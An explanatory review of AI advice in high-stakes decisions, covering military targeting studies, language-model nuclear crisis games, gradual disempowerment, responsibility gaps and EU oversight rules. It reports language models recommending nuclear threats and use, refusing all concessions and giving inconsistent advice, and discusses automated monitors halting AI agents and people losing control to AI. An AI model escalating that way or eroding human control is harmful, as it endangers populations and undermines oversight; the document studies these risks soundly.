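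Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong and enough of the plane was visible to check, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Military training may explain these differences, but the surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with.

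The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which it treats as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. About half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all trials would be roughly 90% of the trials with correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice planes right, so they must often have agreed with the AI's correct advice from the start. The count therefore seems to include trials in which people kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

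An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel provides better evidence of aversion. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) includes the abstract. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting tool, and personnel were reluctant to follow it, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations made them less reluctant. This need not conflict with the reported over-reliance on AI before the Minab strike, because the participants were not under orders to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day.

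### Crisis games played by language models

Most research on AI in larger crises puts language models in charge. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play nations in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in that study escalated at first, some games went as far as nuclear use, and Rivera's team found no predictable pattern.

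Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Both groups played a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China, recommending a response and setting rules for an AI-enabled weapon. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were more aggressive than the experts and sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

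In Payne's own study, the newer models Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

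| Level reached during a game | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation, which occasionally imitated accidents, randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. King's College London's press release *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, but in the paper's main results 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

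Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single recommendations instead of having them play a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and using it in under 2%. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31%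 of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this variation may reflect the countries' real strategies.

The same model often gave different advice when researchers repeated a question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A leader who asked once would not see this disagreement.

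Models used nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's games than in the benchmark, partly because each game gave them many chances to do so. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still far below the rates in the table, so the opponents' behaviour and the choice of scenarios probably matter too. The versions of Claude and Gemini also differed between the studies, but GPT-5.2 was in both. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will show restraint in another.

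None of these studies tested a model advising a person who makes the decision. Lamparth and colleagues had people and models play separately, and the others had no human players. Part of the reason, according to *The Prompt War* (2025), is that researchers can't run games with people and AI often enough to isolate what drives the results. By comparison, that study put each of its written scenarios to a model 100 times. A model that often recommends nuclear threats is dangerous only to the extent that people accept its recommendations, and these games can't measure how often people would catch the bad ones.

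### People who received advice to launch

One small experiment tested people with an AI adviser in simulated nuclear crises. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes how 113 people judged five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI.

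After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% chose to strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had made an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis.

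These percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the increase caused by the reliable AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The AI gave people no new evidence, since its assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators. Participants tended to launch when they thought the chance of an attack was above about 61%, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67% would usually have launched.

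Showing people an AI failure during training seems a promising remedy, though the experiment tested it only on wrong advice. People who had seen the AI fail may have examined its advice critically or ignored it altogether. To distinguish between these explanations, Tao would have needed a crisis in which the AI correctly warned of a danger that people were likely to miss on their own.

The study also had no group with a human adviser, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and a real decision would involve more people and far more fear. Tao points out that real operators might check more carefully because of the stakes, or trust the tool more after years without a failure.

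### What happens to the minutes an AI saves

Suppose a possible attack leaves a government ten minutes to respond. Its staff need six minutes to analyse the warning, so the leader has four minutes to deliberate. An AI tool that does the analysis in two minutes doubles the leader's time to eight. But if the adversary also uses AI, it may be able to prepare an attack faster and with fewer visible signs, which could cut the ten minutes to six.

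| Warning time | Who analyses the warning | Minutes for analysis | Minutes left to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Staff | 6 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | AI | 2 | 8 |
| 6 minutes | AI | 2 | 4 |
| 6 minutes | Staff | 6 | 0 |

When both sides use AI, the leader again has four minutes to deliberate but now depends on the tool, because the staff can't finish their analysis before the deadline if it fails. Yet a government that refused to use AI would have no time to deliberate, so each side has a reason to adopt it even if both would prefer the original ten minutes.

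Faster software also can't make some evidence arrive sooner. If a second radar can confirm or rule out the attack after seven minutes, a leader with ten minutes can wait for it with or without AI, but a leader with six minutes can't.

The example probably overstates the danger for the last minutes of a missile's flight, since an adversary's AI can't speed up a missile already in the air. It fits conventional war and cyberattacks better, because planning takes up more of the time. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using Maven, the targeting system involved in the Minab case, needed 20 people to match a targeting team that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets. Much of the saved time seems to have gone into hitting more targets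 rather than examining each one for longer.

### Losing control without a single disaster

AI might also cause a catastrophe without any one decision going badly wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose influence over the systems that run society, even if no AI is hostile and no single advance transforms what AI can do.

Institutions serve people partly because they need those people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, so people can withhold something when an institution treats them badly. Societies also care for people whose work nobody needs, such as pensioners, but pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and their protections might weaken if institutions stopped needing those workers too. States that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison because they depend less on taxing their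 citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Strong institutions may therefore survive for some time after the need that helped create them has gone.

Competition rewards organisations that replace people. In the projection by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, a better AI left far fewer fact-checking cases worth giving to people. But laws and customers may keep people in a job even when a machine is cheaper, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of the use of nuclear weapons. Such limits are easier to maintain among nine governments than among millions of firms, any of which can gain by breaking them. An organisation can also keep a person who simply approves whatever the AI proposes.

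Steps that each look reasonable to whoever takes them can together make things worse if much of the cost falls on others. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 1 by replacing its staff, but each replacement costs the firms 2 in total, shared equally, because fewer people can afford what they sell. A firm's own decision costs it only 0.02, so it gains 0.98 overall. But if all 100 firms replace their staff, each gains 1 and loses 2. Firms that foresee this could agree to stop, but each would still profit by breaking the agreement.

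Together, these steps may be hard to reverse. Robodebt is a counterexample, since Australia abandoned that automated system after it had done harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, institutions will continue to need people. Defenders of these scenarios can answer that Australians needed about four years to stop Robodebt, even though tribunals, journalists and voters could still act independently of it. If they too came to depend on AI, and few people still had the skills to take the work back, a reversal would be harder. But the scenarios still require continued progress, because people lose their influence only if AI can do most of what institutions need from them.

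If the four premises are independent, someone who gives each a 70% chance should give all four together only a 24% chance. The premises probably aren't independent, since strong competition would also make a reversal harder, so the combined probability could be higher. The argument is more persuasive as an account of how sensible decisions could add up to harm than as a forecast that they will. Kulveit and colleagues think that research, regulation and international coordination could prevent that harm.

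### The case for AI advice in an emergency

Unaided people also make catastrophic mistakes. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that stress and information overload narrow people's attention and make them worse at handling complexity. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer. If this account is right, following the computer would have saved everyone on board.

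AI could also give earlier warning. If the number of infections in an outbreak doubles every four days, a warning that comes eight days earlier lets officials act when a quarter as many people are infected. Suppose each response costs $1 million, and acting early in a real outbreak saves $50 million. A tool that raises 40 false alarms for every real one is worth having, because the 41 responses cost $41 million and save $50 million. This assumes that officials still respond after many false alarms.

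Better forecasts help when they correct an estimate that was on the wrong side of the threshold for acting. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* adds that AI can process far more data than people can and is free of human bias and emotion. The second claim is harder to accept, since language models learn from what people write. Agreement among several models wouldn't add much reassurance either, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

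Some emergencies develop too quickly for anyone to approve each action. In Sharma and Pursiainen's example of an electricity grid, software has milliseconds to prevent a failure from spreading. Halting a dangerous AI system can also require a fast response. Anthropic's automated monitor can block its agents' actions before they run, at a volume no human team could match, whereas OpenAI's security team may have taken weeks to record the breach of the Medicare portal. A mistaken automatic stop loses some work, but that loss is usually minor compared with the serious harm that a stop can prevent.

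Sharma and Pursiainen also acknowledge that AI struggles with new kinds of crisis, for which it has little data. They recommend that people set the goals and limits in unexpected crises and leave only certain tasks to machines. People have little experience of such crises either, but they may be better at recognising that the usual rules no longer apply. Sharma and Pursiainen argue for this division of work but do not measure how well it performs.

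Whether AI advice lowers the risk also depends on which mistake is worse. A false alarm about a nuclear attack could start a war, whereas one about an outbreak wastes money. A tool that could only give reasons to doubt an attack warning would not have caused the extra launches in Tao's experiment. It could still persuade a leader to dismiss a real attack, so it would need testing on both kinds of error.

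Waiting for that testing also carries a risk. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is 0.5% a year and a good AI tool would lower it to 0.4%. Going without the tool for ten years would then add about one percentage point to the chance of a launch in that time. But if the tool has a hidden flaw that raises the yearly chance to 0.7%, adopting it immediately would add about two points compared with waiting. Operators are unlikely to learn from experience in time whether the tool lowers or raises the risk, since even at 0.7% a year an accidental launch would happen only about once in 140 years.

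## Who is responsible: philosophical arguments and studies of blame

If a leader acts on an AI tool's false warning of an attack, people will ask who was responsible. They may mean who caused the disaster, who deserves blame, who must pay, or who has to explain what happened and repair the damage, and the answers can differ. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause a death without deserving blame. The law can make a company pay for a harm that none of its staff could have prevented. A minister who knew nothing about an official's mistake at the time may still have to explain it to parliament and correct it.

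### A dam that fails

Suppose a water company has 60 dams and uses a model to estimate each one's chance of failing over the winter. Lowering a reservoir costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 200 if the dam would otherwise have failed, so the company lowers the water when the chance is above 0.5%. For one dam, the model estimates 0.1%. An analyst checks that the input data are correct and records the estimate. A manager sees that it is well below the threshold and signs a plan to keep the reservoir full. But the dam has an unusual clay core, and its real chance of failing is 5%. It fails and kills people in the town below.

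The model had performed well in tests on hundreds of dams, but few of them had such a core. The analyst and the manager followed a procedure that most engineers would have called sensible. The estimate and the manager's signature both helped cause the disaster, since the company would have lowered the water if the estimate had been right or the manager had refused to sign. It is much less clear that anyone deserves blame.

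### The argument that nobody is responsible

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to hold responsible for its errors. He began with ordinary machines, which an operator can control because the manual describes how they will behave. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

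A learning machine upsets this division because it can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Such a lift will also make errors because it learns by trying things out. If it uses a neural network, nobody can inspect the network to find out what it has or hasn't learned.

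The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge to foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or can foresee enough of what it will do.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. Society could avoid it by giving up such machines, but he thought most people would not accept that.

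### How much control and foresight people have

The claim about control fits some tools better than others. Matthias's lift keeps learning while people ride in it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the decision systems in use today instead apply what they learned in earlier training. A developer can test such a tool knowing that it will stay the same until the next update. The developer of the dam model could have counted the clay-core dams in its training data. The count would have shown that the 0.1% figure deserved less trust, though not that it was wrong.

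Gaps can also arise without any learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that large bureaucracies have long had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody is clearly responsible for it. Suppose the developer, the analyst and the manager would each have had a 20% chance of spotting the dam model's weakness with an extra day's work. Each can truthfully say that their own extra day would probably have made no difference. But if all three had done the extra work, and their chances were independent, the company would have had a 49% chance of finding the weakness. An inquiry that judges each person separately may therefore find no one at fault, even though the three together could well have prevented the error.

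Matthias also requires too much foresight for responsibility. He says that knowing how often a machine works well doesn't help assign responsibility, because it doesn't rule out errors. Yet people are held responsible for risks even when they can't foresee the particular result. Someone who drives with worn brakes is responsible for the risk, even though they don't know whether they will hit anyone. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. If people can be responsible for taking a risk, the responsibility gap covers only the harm that occurs even when everyone has taken reasonable care.

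Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses although nobody was careless, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk "as low as technologically feasible". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison takes for granted what reasonable care requires for AI, which is the hardest part of the question and which nobody has settled yet. They also worry that engineers would set the standard for themselves. Courts judging medical negligence have been moving away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable. Similarly, people living below a dam may not accept a margin of error that its engineers sincerely think is fine.

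### Answering for the choice to use the tool

Even if nobody could foresee a tool's error, the person who chose to use the tool may be responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission. If it unlawfully kills civilians, it is reasonable to hold the commander responsible for their deaths. Ezio Di Nucci goes further, arguing that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* illustrates this with hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget between treatments. If they would have been responsible for dividing it themselves, Di Nucci sees no reason why they should escape responsibility by delegating.

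The argument is stronger for liability than for blame. Suppose doctors make 20 serious errors in every 1,000 cases, and a tool would reduce that to ten. A hospital that adopts the tool knows it will still harm about ten patients in every 1,000. The hospital may owe those patients money and an explanation, but it would be odd to blame it for adopting the tool when refusing would have harmed twice as many. Danaher similarly says that delegating a decision can be blameless even if making the same decision directly would not have been.

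The hospital would deserve blame if it had bought the tool to save money and never tested it. Likewise, the water company's board is responsible for choosing the dam model and for giving one analyst 60 dams to check, but whether it deserves blame depends on what it asked before buying the model. If it never asked how the model performed on unusual dams, it took a risk that asking might have revealed.

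### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, either responsibility can be traced to a person, so there is no gap, or nobody can fittingly be blamed, so the demand for a culprit is mistaken. On this view, if everyone involved with the dam acted well, bereaved families who insist on a culprit make the same mistake as people who look for someone to blame for a lightning strike.

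That may be right about blame, but the families could still reasonably ask for compensation and an explanation. The disagreement with Matthias is also smaller than it looks, because both sides accept that there may be nobody to blame. They disagree about whether this means something has gone wrong.

Kiener (2024) takes nearly the opposite view from Matthias and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm. For the dam, these could include the developer, the board, the analyst and the manager. But having many responsible people doesn't guarantee that any of them will take care. If four people expect to share the consequences of an error equally, each has only a quarter of the incentive to look for it.

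Part of the dispute is older than AI, and discoveries about neural networks won't settle it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace this part to a disagreement about the importance of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers think that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of such reactions. Others think that responsibility depends first on facts about control and knowledge, and that the reactions should follow those facts.

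### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think participants in the debate are wrong to treat responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four kinds, each of which can be absent for its own reasons.

| Kind of responsibility | How a gap can arise with AI | Example from the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: deserving blame | Nobody could predict or control the outcome well enough | Everyone followed a reasonable procedure |
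| Moral accountability: explaining one's actions to other people | The user can't explain the tool's output | The analyst can't tell the families why the model gave 0.1% |
| Public accountability: a public body's duty to explain itself to citizens | Much of the decision moves to technical staff or private suppliers whose work citizens can't examine | A public water company can't disclose its supplier's secret model |
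| Active responsibility: preventing harm in advance | People don't see that a duty is theirs, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out | The supplier and the company each expect the other to check unusual dams |

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. A compensation fund could pay the families even if no one explained the failure. Investigators could reconstruct how a fully transparent model reached 0.1%, but the analyst would still have needed time and training to question that figure before the dam failed.

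For rare disasters, active responsibility probably matters most. Money can't undo deaths, and the threat of liability is a weak incentive because a company's losses, like an individual reviewer's, are limited.

### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are worth having when people face tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People who make such choices may feel guilty whatever they do, and others may punish them unfairly. A machine presumably feels no distress, so letting it choose could spare people this burden, but only if nobody then insisted on tracing the choice back to a person.

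He limits this to reliable systems that take the conflicting obligations into account, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose some of their ability to make moral decisions. He also considers the objection that drawing lots would work just as well. This may be true when two patients have equal claims, but he points out that dividing a budget between hospitals requires someone or something to weigh many considerations.

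That reply raises a problem for his own view. A machine can weigh considerations only if each one has a weight. If the hospital's managers choose the weights, they have already made the tragic choice in general terms. If nobody chooses them, the machine applies weights that nobody has defended. Delegation may still spare a doctor from choosing between two patients at the bedside, which has some value, but it moves the burden to someone else.

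People may also use delegation as an excuse. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering, and give the example of Facebook denying responsibility for antisemitic advertising that its algorithm had made possible. To prevent this, Danaher argues that organisations should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it.

The dam company kept the reservoir full because it had the facts wrong. At a 5% risk of failure, it should clearly have lowered the water, so the choice was not tragic. Many high-loss decisions combine a factual estimate with a conflict of values. A tool that allocates ventilators, for example, has to predict who will survive and follow some rule about whom to favour. Danaher gives a reason not to blame a doctor for the rule's tragic results, but we still need to ask who checked the predictions.

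### A signature without knowledge

Matthias considered having a human expert check a machine's output and take responsibility for it, but rejected the idea because people build such machines for places where no expert is available. A shared decision usually does involve a person, so it may seem that a responsibility gap can't arise.

Having a person present may close a responsibility gap in form only. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs to understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. The dam's manager wanted the dam to be safe and could have refused to sign, but didn't know about the model's weakness. Investigators could tell from the signature whom to question, but blaming the manager would be unfair because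 the manager lacked that knowledge.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe an approver as a gate and a veto holder as a switch. A manager whose signature the company requires is a gate, and so helps to cause every decision, including those the manager approves without reading. Requiring sign-off therefore doesn't guarantee that a person has used their judgement.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the person forms a view independently of the machine. A surgeon using augmented reality sees computer images of internal organs laid over the patient's body. If the images are misplaced, the surgeon's judgement will be wrong too. The dam's manager was in a similar position, because everything the manager knew about the risk came from the model.

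Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean calling a system safe because it has a "human in the loop", without showing what that person achieves. They cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies can help government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. They don't measure how often this happens, but they suggest a good test, which is to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

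### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system may then stay in use, because there is less pressure to fix it once someone has taken the blame. They consider Uber's operator in Tempe a scapegoat, although she was partly at fault.

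Some operators who take the blame were careless, so not all of them are in a crumple zone. To tell the difference, an investigator needs to know how well a careful person would have done in the same job. Suppose 10% of reviewers are careless and miss every error. If careful reviewers catch 95% of errors of a certain kind, there is about a 69% chance that a reviewer who misses one is careless. If careful reviewers catch only 10% of such errors, the chance is about 11%, barely above the original 10%. A test with planted errors could measure how often careful reviewers catch them. Without that rate, an investigator may blame a reviewer for missing an error that most careful reviewers would also have missed.

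### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It sets two conditions, and in both the "system" includes the people and the organisation as well as the machine.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons and to the relevant facts. The dam company failed this condition. Everyone wanted to protect the town, but neither the model's estimate nor the company's procedure properly accounted for the dam's clay core, which was an important fact.

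The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and can't do, and who also recognises that they may have to answer for it and is able to fulfil that role. Suppose the supplier's engineers knew that the model was untested on clay cores but thought safety was the company's concern, while the manager knew that safety was part of the job but had never heard about the problem with clay cores. The condition would not be met, because nobody had both the knowledge and the sense of duty. The Minab school strike may have involved a similar split between military staff and Palantir over who was checking for outdated intelligence.

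These conditions don't require a person to watch the machine constantly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs could be under meaningful human control without supervision. A driver with a hand near the wheel but no time to react might not have such control.

The account's main weakness is that it depends on words such as "relevant" and "sufficient", so a designer can learn from it what to look for but not how much is enough. This is a serious limitation for rare disasters, because nobody fully understands how a system will behave in conditions it has never operated in. The tracing condition could still be useful if it required someone to know the limits of what had been tested, as the supplier's engineers did.

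### How much the person can influence

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish between trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction. They classify an arrangement by its "real queries", the points at which different answers from the person can lead to different results. The distinction shows that people with the same job title can have very different degrees of influence. If the dam software prompted the manager for ten answers and ignored them all, the manager's role would still be trivial monitoring.

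| Arrangement | The manager's part in the dam decision | What is likely to go wrong | How easily an investigator can assign responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Accepts or stops the one plan the model proposes | Tiredness, automation bias, or lack of courage to stop the plan | Easily, but to someone with little influence |
| Endpoint action | Chooses between several plans | The list is incomplete or hard to understand, and nobody checks the choice | Fairly easily, because there was one choice |
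| Involved interaction | Works through the plan with the model, answering questions at several stages | Roles become unclear, or many small exchanges have little effect on the result | With difficulty, because the result depends on many steps |

They favour involved interaction, partly because the machine's questions show what it is doing. If the dam software had asked what the core was made of, an engineer might have realised the answer mattered. Several small questions can also be easier to handle than one large choice. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between more than a million plans, too many for anyone to read as a list.

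Chiodo and colleagues argue that a trade-off is "unavoidable". The more the person and the machine exchange, the easier it is to explain how they reached a result, but the harder it is to say whose contribution caused a failure. They use mathematics to classify the arrangements between person and machine, but they argue for the trade-off in words and don't prove it. A company can also reduce the trade-off by storing the software and every answer the person gave, so that an investigator can change one answer at a time and see whether the result changes. For 20 yes-or-no questions, this takes 20 runs. Testing every pair of answers takes another 190, so the work grows quickly but isn't impossible. The method works less well if the machine's later questions depend on earlier answers, because nobody knows how the person would have answered questions they never saw.

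An investigator can immediately name the person in a trivial-monitoring arrangement, but that person is the least likely to have been able to prevent the harm. An organisation that favours arrangements in which the responsible person is easy to identify could therefore choose the one most likely to create a crumple zone.

When nobody can tell whose contribution caused a harm, a court can still divide the compensation. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, although nobody could show which exposure led to the disease. In the dam case, a court might find that the supplier's silence about clay cores added three percentage points to the risk and the company's inadequate checking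 added one. Under the same rule, the supplier would pay three quarters of the compensation. Estimating those contributions would be hard because nobody keeps a record of exposure to bad advice.

### Whom people blame

Psychologists and business researchers have studied whom people actually blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described to participants crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was mainly in control and the other could step in, and the researchers varied which was a person and which was a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

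When a person reviews an AI's output, mistakes are usually shared, because the tool was wrong and the reviewer could have corrected it but didn't. The result therefore suggests that the public will pay too little attention to faults in the tool, and Awad and colleagues warn that juries might do the same. But participants judged short descriptions of imaginary crashes with a single victim. Jurors hear weeks of evidence, and a disaster that kills thousands might provoke more anger at a company than at an operator.

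Delegating to a machine may also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025), participants could earn more by reporting higher die rolls than they had seen. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who instead had a machine report for them and could only set it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest. Participants requested less cheating when they had to write explicit rules for the machine.

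One explanation is that people feel less responsible when they don't have to spell out the lie. Another is that some participants didn't think it was cheating to choose a goal halfway between accuracy and profit. Either way, they chose the goal and earned money from it, so the vagueness of the instruction doesn't seem to make them less responsible. The experiment also somewhat supports the worry about agency laundering. But it involved small sums and deliberate cheating, whereas most failures in high-loss decisions are probably honest mistakes.

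Business leaders disagree about who should be responsible for AI errors at work. Wharton School researchers surveyed more than 1,000 leaders in 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* About a quarter held the employee using the tool responsible for a consequential error, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the supplier, and about 10% were unsure. At those rates, two leaders picked at random would name the same party about 20% of the time.

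This doesn't show that companies lack rules. Leaders might agree within each firm but disagree across firms because their policies differ. Respondents who thought several parties shared the responsibility may also have had to pick one. Most respondents were managers and executives, who might judge differently from employees, whom a quarter of respondents blamed.

Entrepreneur also reports a case in which the answers could easily differ. An employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The account comes from an executive at a firm that sells employee-monitoring software, which has an interest in such stories. If it is accurate, the employee made an ordinary mistake, but the tool sent at least 50 messages a minute, too many for anyone to check.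 Whoever let it send emails without a limit turned the employee's mistake into a large one.

### From who is blamed to who ought to answer

These studies can't settle who ought to be held responsible. Even if most people blamed the analyst for the dam failure, the analyst would still have had no way of knowing about the model's weakness. Even a philosopher who ties responsibility to resentment would ask whether the resentment was justified, and people who knew more about the case might resent someone else. Managers may disagree about who is responsible even if there is a right answer, but their disagreement shows that a company shouldn't rely on its staff to work it out, since each person may expect someone else to do the checking.

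Evidence about blame is more useful for predicting how people will decide. The water company should lower a reservoir when the chance of dam failure is above 0.5%. A manager who cared only about avoiding blame would lower it only above 50% if they expected as much blame for lowering the water needlessly as for a dam failure. If they expected 20 times as much blame for a failure, the threshold would be about 5%, still ten times too high. Neither the car study nor the Wharton survey measured how much blame people expect for a needless precaution, even though a cautious reviewer would face needless precautions far more often than disasters.

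## What governance requires, and what it should measure

Fear of blame is a poor guide to when a reviewer should step in, so lawmakers have tried to define the reviewer's role directly. Their rules mostly describe what a reviewer must be able to do and rarely set a minimum level of performance.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include tools for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers (Annex III) and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I). The Act excludes military uses, so it would not apply to a targeting system like Maven.

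The duties begin with the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the current text, lists what the design must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
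- stop the system safely.

The list in Article 14 covers what people overseeing a system should be able to do, but not how well they must do it. Suppose a bank's reviewers know about automation bias and have a stop button, but catch only 5% of the tool's errors. The provider could argue that it had met every item on the list. A regulator could reply that Article 14 also requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", but the text sets no figure for effectiveness. The item on awareness of over-reliance is especially weak, since physicians who had taken a course on AI errors still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

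Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think using it as instructed creates a risk. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and cooperate with the authorities. The provider therefore has to show that oversight is possible, and the deployer has to show that it appointed suitable people. A practitioner writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says deployers often assume all this is the vendor's job.

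Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, has a stricter rule that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check catches fewer errors if both people look at the same blurred image, since they will tend to make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

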